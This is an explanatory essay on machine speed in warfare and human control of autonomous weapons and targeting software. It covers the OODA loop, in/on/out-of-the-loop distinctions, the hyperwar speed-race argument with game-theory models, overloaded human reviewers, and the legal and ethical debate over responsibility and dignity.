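# Machine speed in war, human control, and ethical oversight during AI training

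## Where people stand in a military decision

Armed forces use software to find targets, to recommend which ones to strike and, in some weapons, to fire without waiting for a person. Some of these systems run at machine speed, finishing the whole sequence before anyone could assess what they are about to do. According to an essay on The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, mines have killed without a fresh human decision for well over a century, and in 1979 the United States fielded Captor, a torpedo that lies anchored on the seabed and launches itself when its sensors confirm a designated target in range. Better sensors and artificial intelligence now let armed forces automate many more weapons in this way, as well as the staff work that comes before anyone fires.

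Some soldiers and analysts conclude that people will drop out of military decisions because humans are too slow. Others reply that people must keep making these decisions, however much time that takes. A third view is that the time to apply human values is earlier, while engineers are designing and training the machine. The argument is hard to follow without a few terms, the oldest of which comes from an American fighter pilot.

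### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd, a retired US Air Force colonel, drew on years of reading military history for his briefing *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. It describes combat as a cycle of four steps. A fighter observes what is happening, orients himself (works out what it means, given what he knows and expects), decides and acts. The action changes the situation, so he observes again. Military writers call this cycle the OODA loop, or the decision loop.

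The idea began with Boyd's work on aircraft. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, so that the pilot could choose when to fight. He later generalised this, arguing that a side wins by going through the cycle more quickly than its opponent, and ideally by getting inside the opponent's loop. He explained the advantage mainly by its effect on the enemy's mind. By the time the slower pilot has worked out where the other is turning, the other has turned again, so the slower pilot is responding to a situation that no longer exists. After a few rounds, his picture of the fight no longer matches what is happening. Boyd expected such an enemy to over-react to some things and under-react to others until his whole organisation fell into confusion. Only relative speed matters here, so a staff that plans in a day is fast against one that needs a week but slow against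 one that needs an hour.

Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to Boyd's published slides, explains that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. He also quotes Boyd's line that "Machines do not fight wars. People fight wars." If the orientation is mistaken, a faster cycle only produces the mistake sooner. The historian Michael Hankins has complained that the loop is so vague that admirers and critics both find what they want in it. Still, it has become standard doctrine. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) note in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that the US Marine Corps uses it to describe the basic sequence of command.

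Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to make observing, orienting and acting much faster, while deciding will still need a person's judgment and experience. If they are right, the commander's decision will take up a larger share of each cycle. For example, if a staff takes fifty minutes to gather reports, interpret them and pass on orders, and the commander takes ten minutes to decide, the decision takes a sixth of the cycle. If machines cut the fifty minutes to one, the same ten minutes become about nine tenths of it. Anyone who wants more speed will then look first at the commander, who is no slower than before. Simonetti and Tripodi also mention the prospect of "hyperwar", in which human decisions almost vanish from the loop.

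### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to this cycle.

A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked.

A person is *on the loop* if the system selects and attacks targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Aegis, the air-defence system on US warships, has an automatic mode in which it engages incoming missiles while the crew monitors it.

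People are *out of the loop* if they can't step in before the attack happens. The usual example is Harpy, an Israeli munition. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes it in *Target Selection by Machines* (Articles of War, 2026). Operators can launch Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar falls silent, Harpy breaks off the attack.

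The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not as firm as the terms suggest. The essay on The Cove lists the automatic mode of Aegis among systems that run on settings people fixed beforehand. It also reports that the crew will intervene if the system seems to malfunction, and that they know it may be too late. Whether the crew is on the loop or out of it depends on whether a veto still counts when it may come after the missile has launched. The essay proposes replacing "out of the loop" with "human starts the loop", since even with a land mine, somebody chose the weight that sets it off and somebody chose where to bury it. That correction is fair, but the new name doesn't change what happens after launch.

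The more serious problem is that the labels describe a weapon's setting and don't show how much the person understands. One officer might spend twenty minutes reviewing drone footage and consulting a lawyer before approving a strike, while another approves the next line on a list after twenty seconds. Both are in the loop. The person who launches a Harpy is out of the loop, but may understand what the weapon will attack (radars whose signals are in its library) better than the second officer understands why a building is on the list.

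According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do. It separately requires human "judgment" over the use of force, meaning that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they need not control it manually. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), prefer the term "meaningful human control", by which they mean that people must have enough information, time and power over an attack to be accountable for it.

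### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A decision-support system recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person.

Governments have spent years on the exact wording of the first definition, in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The group's draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, almost every system would fall outside the definition, because somebody always sets the parameters. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*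 transcript, the group's chair tells delegates that it adopted its final report, with an agreed characterisation of these weapons, on 4 September 2026.

The line is hard to draw because selecting a target is a long process. In the NATO process Sari describes, political guidance determines which kinds of target commanders may consider. Staff then locate candidates, collect information about them, check the intelligence, confirm that each one is a lawful military objective, and rank those that remain. Immediately before firing, someone must confirm that the object about to be attacked is the one on the list. Software can do parts of nearly every step. According to Sari, an autonomous weapon is distinguished by the machine's selection, after activation, of the particular object it will hit.

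Decision-support software can do almost all the work of choosing targets while leaving the final approval to a person. Suppose a program analyzes drone video and intercepted calls and produces a ranked list of buildings, an officer approves the top forty, and pilots bomb them. No autonomous weapon is involved, but if the officer has no time to check any entry, the program determines what the pilots hit and the officer's approval is a formality. The human role can therefore disappear through the way people use decision-support software, as well as through the design of an autonomous weapon.

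Rules that cover only weapons leave out AI used in mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House Armed Services Committee bill that would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to such planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change".

### The life of a system

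Long before any of this happens in a war, people have made a series of choices about the system.

Human involvement in a military decision begins when officials specify what a system is for, what it may attack and when, if ever, it must wait for a person. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute note for a March 2026 event places this work in procurement, when a ministry is buying the system. In the United States, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts.

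People also choose the data a weapon relies on. For Harpy, a person decided which radar signatures belong in its library. A system that recognises vehicles by sight needs labelled pictures, and somebody has to decide whether to include civilian lorries that resemble rocket launchers, or launchers under snow. Leaving out such cases is also a choice, though people may make it without noticing.

In engineering, training is the stage at which a computer adjusts a model until its answers fit the examples. Sari's second case, the SPICE-250 bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael, has a mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and then matches what its seeker detects against them. People decide which errors to penalise during this process and how sure the system must be before it treats something as a match. In an area with ten launchers and a thousand ordinary lorries, a loose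 threshold might flag all ten launchers and twenty lorries, so that two thirds of the matches are wrong. A strict one might flag seven launchers and two lorries. Data alone cannot show which setting is correct, because that depends on how many launchers it is acceptable to let escape to spare a lorry driver's life. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement, perhaps without realising it.

Testing should show whether and where the system behaves as its makers intended. The loose threshold above would flag two hundred lorries in an area that held ten thousand, so good results on an empty range prove little about a busy road. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The policy also requires the system to keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or ask an operator.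 In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for tests in realistic and variable environments because a commander cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

In the approval stage that follows, lawyers carry out a weapons review to check that the state can use a new weapon lawfully. The United States requires another round of signatures from senior officials before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this round for urgent military need.

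When a system is used, a commander chooses whether to send it, where, for how long and against what. The UN experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The settings can vary a good deal for the same machine. According to the essay on The Cove, an Aegis ship in the confines of the Persian Gulf needs different settings from one far out in the Pacific.

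Finally, US policy requires a system to be tested again after engineers change its software or it changes through machine learning, so an update reopens choices that had seemed settled.

From here on, *training time* means everything before a system is used: specification, data, training, testing and approval. Engineers use the term much more narrowly. *Run time* is the period in which the system is in use, and some of it is slow. A ship's crew may spend days on the settings of a weapon that will later fire within seconds, and an argument that people cannot keep up with the firing does not apply to those days.

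### What the law asks, and when

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, puts three main demands on anyone who attacks.

- **Distinction:** as the legal journal *JUSTICE* summarises it, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military targets.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
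- **Precaution:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

People can settle part of this early by establishing during training that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets. But as Sari stresses, the duty to verify concerns the particular object, and a general rule about launchers does not establish whether the object a sensor detects is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Proportionality is even harder to settle early because it depends on who is nearby. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians, so a correct judgment about it in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon.

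According to Sari, the Red Cross concludes that when people activate the weapon, they must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make will be lawful, which is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari objects that at activation there is no particular target yet to judge. His objection is strong for a weapon used in a town, but weaker for one used against warships in an empty stretch of sea, where little that matters is likely to change between launch and impact.

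He sees three ways to design for the gap. The system can hand the decision back to a person, but then it loses the speed it was built for. It can make the assessment itself, though current systems are widely thought to be incapable of assessing proportionality. Or it can break off whenever such an assessment is needed, which will often make it of little use. Somebody chooses among these options well before the action, which raises the question of where moral judgment can enter if no one can deliberate during it.

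## The case that speed will push people out

Some military writers think that people will stop deliberating during combat. They argue that machines can complete the decision loop faster than people can, that the side with the faster loop wins, and that rivals know this and will not hold back. They conclude that each side will sooner or later remove the person who slows its loop, even if both would have preferred to keep people in place.

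On this argument, machines could displace officers without having better judgment, as long as they are faster and the fighting is of a kind where acting quickly matters more than making the right decision.

### From Adams to the speed race

Thomas K. Adams made an early version of the argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an essay published in 2001 in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College, and reprinted there in 2011. He expected weapons to become too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, and fighting to become too complex for people to follow.

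Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense under President Obama, would later sponsor the idea. Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019) quotes him asking, about war at machine speed, "at what point is the human an impediment?" The same article forecasts missiles that fly near the ground at a mile per second, so a crew that detects one twenty miles away would have twenty seconds to respond.

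While in office, Work gave a more cautious answer than his question suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that he told an audience in 2016 that the Pentagon wanted to enhance and accelerate human control of its forces, not replace it. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, worried that Work was too optimistic in expecting people and machines together to beat robots without oversight, according to a report that Hurst (2016) reposted. An excerpt on the Lifeboat Foundation's site gives Kendall's reason, which was that an enemy who worries less about killing civilians can decide more quickly. On this account, the enemy could gain some speed by skipping checks, even if his machines were no better.

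John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who runs an AI company, gave the forecast its best-known name in a 2017 article, "On Hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their vision of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. In a later text, Husain and Allen expect people to keep giving broad instructions while machines make thousands of individual decisions without further approval.

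Hyperwar covers more than autonomous weapons. A 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute explained that the speed would come in almost equal parts from faster analysis of intelligence and from software that helps commanders decide. A campaign in which human pilots drop every bomb could therefore still become hyperwar.

Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, describes a decision that he thinks people could not make in time. Planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces and estimate who would win. Husain proposes dividing the battlefield into a grid and running that comparison for every square, with a time limit, so that a fast missile counts in many squares and a tank in few. The program then looks for the smallest movement of its own forces that would do the most damage. As units move, thousands of these results change at once, too many for any commander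 to read or act on. Husain concludes that a small force of drones under such a program could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at the points that matter. That is a strong claim for a system he describes only in outline. He also has a commercial interest, since he founded the AI company SparkCognition, on whose board Allen has sat.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes a more careful version of the argument. He gave it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, announced in CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (December 2025). Scharre begins with air defences, which armed forces have been able to run automatically since at least the 1980s. He imagines this small area of machine control growing over several decades until swarms of thousands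 of drones fight each other along a whole front. People would then be like a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but can't step in during play. Scharre reports that some Chinese scholars call the tipping point a "battlefield singularity". The phrase shows that Chinese writers have thought about the same possibility, but it is poor evidence that Beijing has decided to remove its own officers, since scholars can name a danger without recommending it.

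Scharre attributes the change to an "arms race in speed". He borrows a question from Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions, but make them faster. A race in speed differs from an arms race in the usual sense, which Scharre denied was happening in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he puts AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. But a race in speed doesn't need a surge in spending, since a navy can join it by switching a system it already owns to automatic.

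Twenty-five years after Adams wrote, people still make most of the decisions. Scharre noted in October 2025 that soldiers were steering most of the drones over Ukraine by remote control. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that analysts had declared people obsolete in war before, and had exaggerated. New weapons from the stirrup to the atomic bomb changed how people fought but left people as the only ones deciding. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), Ben Zweibelson thinks advanced AI could be the first exception. If he is right, the earlier false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem that people will keep making the decisions.

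### How good the premises are

The claim that machines cycle faster is easiest to defend in computer networks, where nothing has to travel or reload. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security site, cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would reach an hour by the end of that year. A defender who sends every repair to a colleague for review uses up some of that time. Planning may speed up as well. Computer Weekly reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expect software to simulate thousands of approaches to a battle and so shorten the time between preparing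 and acting.

It is less clear that the faster side wins. In Sempere's *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre gives the historical example of the American advance on Baghdad in 2003. American bombing had knocked out Iraqi headquarters and radio links, so Iraqi commanders were reacting to events that were already over, which is the effect Boyd described. But the Americans achieved this largely by slowing the enemy down, with people making the decisions. A writer in Small Wars Journal argues that Boyd's loop is not about deciding faster at all, since a good decision depends on what the opponent is doing.

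The pressure to remove a person also depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. Suppose an air force needs six hours to rearm its aircraft and fly them back to the target area, and an officer needs ten minutes to review the next target. Removing the officer shortens the cycle from 370 minutes to 360, which is less than 3 percent. The pressure is far greater when the officer does the same job for a drone that is already circling overhead and can dive in five seconds.

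Much of the evidence for the premise about rivals comes from officials' public statements. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. Such statements also give Chinese planners good reason to expect no restraint from Washington, and the planners can quote them in their own budget requests. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* disputes that this race is inevitable. It traces the pursuit of speed to a philosophy of war that began in the US military and that the military could therefore give up.

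The three premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because armed forces will remove a person only if the delay harms them more than the person helps. Suppose a program recommends 100 targets, of which 90 are real launchers and 10 are lorries. A reviewer catches 6 of the 10 mistakes, but 18 launchers drive away while he works. If a commander thinks sparing one lorry is worth letting more than three launchers escape, he should keep the reviewer. If he thinks it is worth fewer than three, he will want to remove the reviewer. The decision therefore depends not only on speed but also on how many errors people catch and how much the commander minds them.

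Each of these claims meets its own body of evidence later on.

| Claim | What tests it |
|---|---|
| Machines complete the loop before people can decide | The record of air defences and other weapons that must act within seconds |
| The faster side wins | The same record, and the campaigns in Gaza and Iran |
| Rivals will not hold back | The diplomacy over limits, and whether states could check that others keep them |
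| The person contributes less than the delay costs | Experiments on people who decide with machine advice, and the way officers approved targets in Gaza and Iran |

### What happens to the reviewers

Even if no general orders people out of the loop, the number of decisions may push them out. Suppose five officers review the targets that a program recommends, and each review takes ten minutes. Together they can review 30 targets an hour. If the program recommends 42 an hour, the backlog grows by 12 every hour. After ten hours, 120 targets are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours for review, by which time a mobile rocket launcher has probably moved. If someone then connects more sensors and the program recommends 1,000 targets an hour, the five officers have 18,000 seconds between them to review those targets, so to keep up they could spend only 18 seconds on each.

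The commander can fix the smaller backlog by adding two officers, because seven can clear 42 cases an hour. He would need 167 officers to give each of the 1,000 cases ten minutes. But extra staff help only with volume, and a ten-minute review is too slow when a missile will arrive in twenty seconds, however many officers are on shift.

Hill and Gerras (2024) describe what people do in the position of those five officers. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras teach at the US Army War College, and their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, is the second in a series of three that they wrote in September 2024, according to War Room's *Beyond Intuition* (2024), a podcast from the college's online journal. They dispute the Pentagon's official expectation that the future belongs to "humans with AI". The reasoning behind it is that people and machines each have useful abilities that the other lacks,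 so the two together have more abilities than either alone, and should therefore do better. Hill and Gerras accept everything but the last step. An officer with excellent judgment can still decide badly in a system that gives him no time to use it.

In their account, decisions arrive faster and become harder as sensors multiply, armed forces field more autonomous vehicles, and the links between them grow more complicated. A late decision also makes the ones after it worse, because the program based its next recommendation on a situation that has since changed.

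People then become the bottleneck. They can't slow the pace, so they tire, lose track, and begin to decide badly, late or not at all. Hill and Gerras think an officer in this position can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is hard to find when every colleague is in the same state, and giving up goes against military culture. That leaves improvising, for which Hill and Gerras describe three methods.

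One way to keep up with machine speed is to bundle decisions. Instead of judging forty launchers separately, an officer approves "launchers in the northern valley" as a package and lets the program decide which objects belong in it. His unit may still report that a person is in the loop, but in practice he is at best on the loop, supervising decisions whose content he hasn't seen.

Another is to defer to the machine by accepting its recommendations without making the required checks. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who used Lavender, a program that recommended people in Gaza as targets. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, close to the 18 seconds in the example above.

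The officer can also change the system's settings without permission. He might lower the priority of some decisions so that they go to someone more junior, give himself longer to answer, have the screen show a summary instead of the full file, or let the program handle more cases by itself. Each of these changes relieves the pressure that day but can do harm elsewhere. If he takes longer to answer, the units waiting for him are no longer coordinated with the rest. If he reads only summaries, he may miss a detail that would have changed his mind.

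Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain how such damage spreads. Perrow argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts are complex and depend closely on one another, because a small fault in one part quickly causes a fault in the next. Hill and Gerras add that shortcuts that seem to work become routine, so the problems they cause can build up for a long time before anyone notices.

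The essay's title comes from an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt and can't keep up, so they stuff the chocolates into their mouths and clothes. The supervisor returns, finds no unwrapped chocolates and calls for the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras are mainly interested in the two workers, but the supervisor matters as much. She could have slowed the belt, but she didn't because the workers had hidden the evidence that it was too fast. A headquarters that counts approved targets per day could make the same mistake.

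She also shows a weakness in the mechanism, which assumes that nobody can slow the flow of decisions. This is true when a ship is under missile attack, since the enemy decides how many missiles to fire, but often false in a bombing campaign, where a commander chooses how many targets to request and may choose not to strike most of those on a list. The essay is also an argument from psychology supported by one reported case, and it does not measure how often officers behave this way.

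If Hill and Gerras are right, though, human review will first become a formality and then disappear because it still takes time. The piece in The Cipher Brief describes the formality as the worst of both options, because the armed force accepts the delay without getting the safety that was supposed to justify it. A commander who sees this can make the review real again, by slowing the system or narrowing its job, or he can abolish it. Abolishing it will be tempting in the middle of a war, when a rival may already have abolished its own.

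### The race as a game

A small game shows how having a rival affects a state's choice. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in the decision or remove them. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that state.

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A removes people** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

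If B keeps its people, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by removing them. If B removes its people, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by removing them. A does better by removing people whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both remove them and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains an advantage, and both lose the officer who might have caught a mistake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the speed race.

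The result depends on the payoff of 4 for removing people alone, which assumes that the machines work. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that present systems struggle to tell combatants apart, and that using them too early could lead to wrong targets and escalation. Suppose these risks reduce the payoff to 2. Now A does better by matching B, whether B keeps its people (3 against 2) or removes them (1 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability that B keeps people in the decision. Keeping its own people then gives A an average of 3*p*, and removing them gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Keeping them is better whenever *p* is more than one half. In this version, two states can both hold back without any sacrifice if they trust each other. If they don't, they will race, although neither wants to.

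The race would also disappear if reviewers caught so many errors that the slower side did fairly well even against a fully automatic enemy. Its score might then rise from 0 to 2, and it should keep its human reviewers whatever the other side does.

These games describe fights in which one side's loop runs against the other's, such as two swarms of drones or an attacker and a defender in a computer network. They fit missile defence badly, because a crew with twenty seconds to react needs an automatic mode however long the enemy took to decide to fire. An agreement between the two states to keep people in their decisions would not give the crew more time. In a campaign against an enemy with no comparable software, there is no rival loop to keep up with, so the pressure for speed must come from elsewhere, such as a commander who wants more targets.

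### Will go, or should go

Writers on hyperwar often move within a paragraph from predicting that people will leave the loop to recommending that they do. Husain, after describing contests in which AI outperformed people, asks "why aren't we moving faster to embrace the inevitable?" But an inevitable change will happen whether or not anyone embraces it, and if this one can be delayed, he needs to give a reason not to delay it.

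Others who accept much of the forecast recommend something different. Scharre expects strong pressure to take people out of at least some decisions, but he thinks keeping human control over warfare is essential because he doesn't know how anyone would end a war that runs faster than people can follow. In *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (Axios, 2021), Work still expected success to depend on making faster decisions with the help of algorithms. He had told CNAS (2020), the think tank where Scharre works, that operators must be able to trust a machine before they delegate to it, and that a lack of this trust was one of the things holding autonomy back.

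Hill and Gerras call machines that kill without human intervention "probably inevitable" and add that they take no pleasure in it. Their one argument for the recommendation that doesn't depend on speed is that a machine designed to weigh the risk to people might make more compassionate choices than a person working from a machine's list. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, who found that people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If officers react to targets the same way, putting a person at the end of an automated process could make that person more callous. But choosing whom to hire is very different from choosing whom to kill, and the finding could equally be a reason to keep algorithms from drawing up the list.

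The piece in The Cipher Brief recommends removing people first from decisions that can be reversed and where mistakes stay contained, such as letting software repair a flaw in an isolated computer. Lethal strikes can't be reversed and are harder to contain, so it recommends waiting for much better evidence from testing before doing the same for them, even though adversaries may not wait.

An official will act differently depending on which of the two claims he thinks he has accepted. If he treats the forecast as settled, he will see almost no chance that a rival will hold back. In the second version of the game, where both sides could hold back without losing anything, that belief alone makes removing people the better choice. A rival who sees him do so will conclude that the forecast was right.

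## The case that people must keep the decision

Many people who accept that machines are faster still think a person should make the decision to kill. In their view, a state that hands that decision to a machine does something wrong even if it wins the battle. They argue that the law of war requires judgments only people can make, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death no person chose, and that a victim suffers an extra wrong if the process that kills him cannot grasp what a life is worth.

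Their most thorough critic is Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, who made his case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Harvard National Security Journal later ran a symposium on the paper, with two replies and a final answer from Heller.

### Legal judgments

Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. An officer who expects to kill three civilians while destroying a rocket launcher has to decide whether three is too many, and the rule specifies no number. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that people made these rules for other people, with human weaknesses in mind. A machine can apply a threshold that someone gave it, but it has no conception of the value of the lives at stake.

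A narrower legal objection is that an autonomous weapon may be too unpredictable to use lawfully. As *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains, the law prohibits attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. If an autonomous weapon is unpredictable enough, it is hard to see how anyone could direct it at all. Better engineering could answer this objection if tests showed that the weapon was predictable in the kind of place where it would be used.

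Better engineering would not resolve the objection about mercy. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), warned that these weapons would break the law and also undermine "essential non-legal safeguards for civilians." The law permits a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy but doesn't require it. *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, focuses on stories of soldiers who held their fire in such cases and treats their freedom to do so as valuable. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) similarly argues that a weapon could follow every rule and still conflict with the rules' humane purpose.

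Heller replies that the rules are simpler than his critics think. The principle of distinction depends mostly on what a soldier can see. A man in enemy uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight, and a man who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller calls this the law's "machine logic". He thinks soldiers can obey the law only because it works this way, since people are very bad at reading each other's minds. He also thinks human soldiers' fear and anger cause more deaths than their compassion prevents.

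He therefore proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the state has shown that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers would.

Schwarz and Renic criticize the evidence about machines in that comparison. Heller had cited a product that detects weapons with "nearly 95% certainty". They trace that figure to a company's promotional video about finding concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that machines will behave better than people in battle "an article of faith". Heller agreed that such corporate claims deserve great skepticism, but said that his critics' confidence in human soldiers was an article of faith too. According to Heller, Marta Bo, the symposium's third contributor, doubts that anyone can make the comparison properly while statistics on human targeting errors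 are lacking.

Heller is persuasive about uniforms and white flags but less so about proportionality. Software can count the people near a launcher, but someone must already have decided how many are too many. His test is also stricter than his enthusiasm suggests. He thinks machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but may need decades to do so in close fighting in dense cities, if they ever do.

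### A platoon leader's mistake

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, opposes Heller but draws almost the same boundary for autonomous weapons. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but rejects them for close combat on the ground.

Ramos's reason is that soldiers there have to interpret ambiguous scenes. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Ramos says soldiers infer people's intentions from their behaviour, the setting and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned, which he does not consider judgment.

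The story Ramos tells doesn't quite fit this argument. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. His men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos had experienced men, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still judged wrongly. He grants that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

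That is a good argument for giving a platoon leader better advice, but weak evidence that people judge better than machines. The story is more relevant to what happens after a mistake, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody who can do what Ramos did. Suppose such a weapon destroys a bus full of civilians that it has mistaken for a troop carrier. The programmers had warned the buyer that it would sometimes err, and they could not have foreseen this error because the weapon learned from data. The commander had good reason to expect troop carriers where he sent it, and he had no control over which vehicle it picked. The machine picked the bus, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded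 that no one could fairly take the blame, a problem philosophers call the *responsibility gap*. He also held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be blamed, so he thought it would be wrong to use these weapons.

Heller answers that the people who set the machine's targeting rules decided to kill, because the machine carried out those rules and chose nothing itself. He considers the accountability gap "significantly overstated" and sees no great difference between autonomous weapons and human soldiers in terms of criminal responsibility. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, agree that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's use. Bo disagrees with Heller about much else, but also disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, must always leave gaps in accountability.

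Schwarz and Renic ask whether setting up a system in advance is the same as deciding in the moment to kill someone. Heller himself accepts that nobody can know beforehand every target such a weapon will engage.

A chain of people may be involved without any of them having done wrong. In the bus example, the programmers and the commander may all have behaved reasonably. An honest mistake by a human soldier is not normally a crime either, so Heller is right that the machine changes little on that point. But when a machine fires, there is no soldier who can tell an inquiry or a bereaved family what he saw and why he fired.

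A state can close part of the gap by naming in advance an officer who will answer for whatever the weapon does. Whether this is fair depends on what he knew. Suppose tests on similar terrain show that the weapon hits the wrong vehicle once in 200 attacks, and he orders 40 attacks. He has accepted a chance of about 18 percent that it will make at least one such mistake, and it is reasonable to hold him responsible if it does. If nobody has tested the weapon on such terrain, he is taking the blame for a risk whose size nobody knew.

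The argument about responsibility supports testing, honest information and the power to refuse more than it supports requiring human approval before every shot. It also counts against approvals that are only a formality, because an officer who has twenty seconds to check each name on a list will take the blame for choices the software made.

### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, did the most to bring the argument from dignity into the debate. Heyns (2017) called killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". In a passage that Heller quotes, he wrote that a machine without morality or mortality cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He argued that a person should therefore make the decision afresh each time.

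Rosert and Sauer (2019) argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners should rely on the argument from dignity rather than on the danger to civilians. Better sensors may one day tell civilians from soldiers, and a campaign built on that danger would then lose most of its case. Relying on the danger to civilians also implies that there is nothing wrong with machines killing soldiers, as long as no civilian is harmed. The argument from dignity protects soldiers too, and it would still apply however accurate the weapons became.

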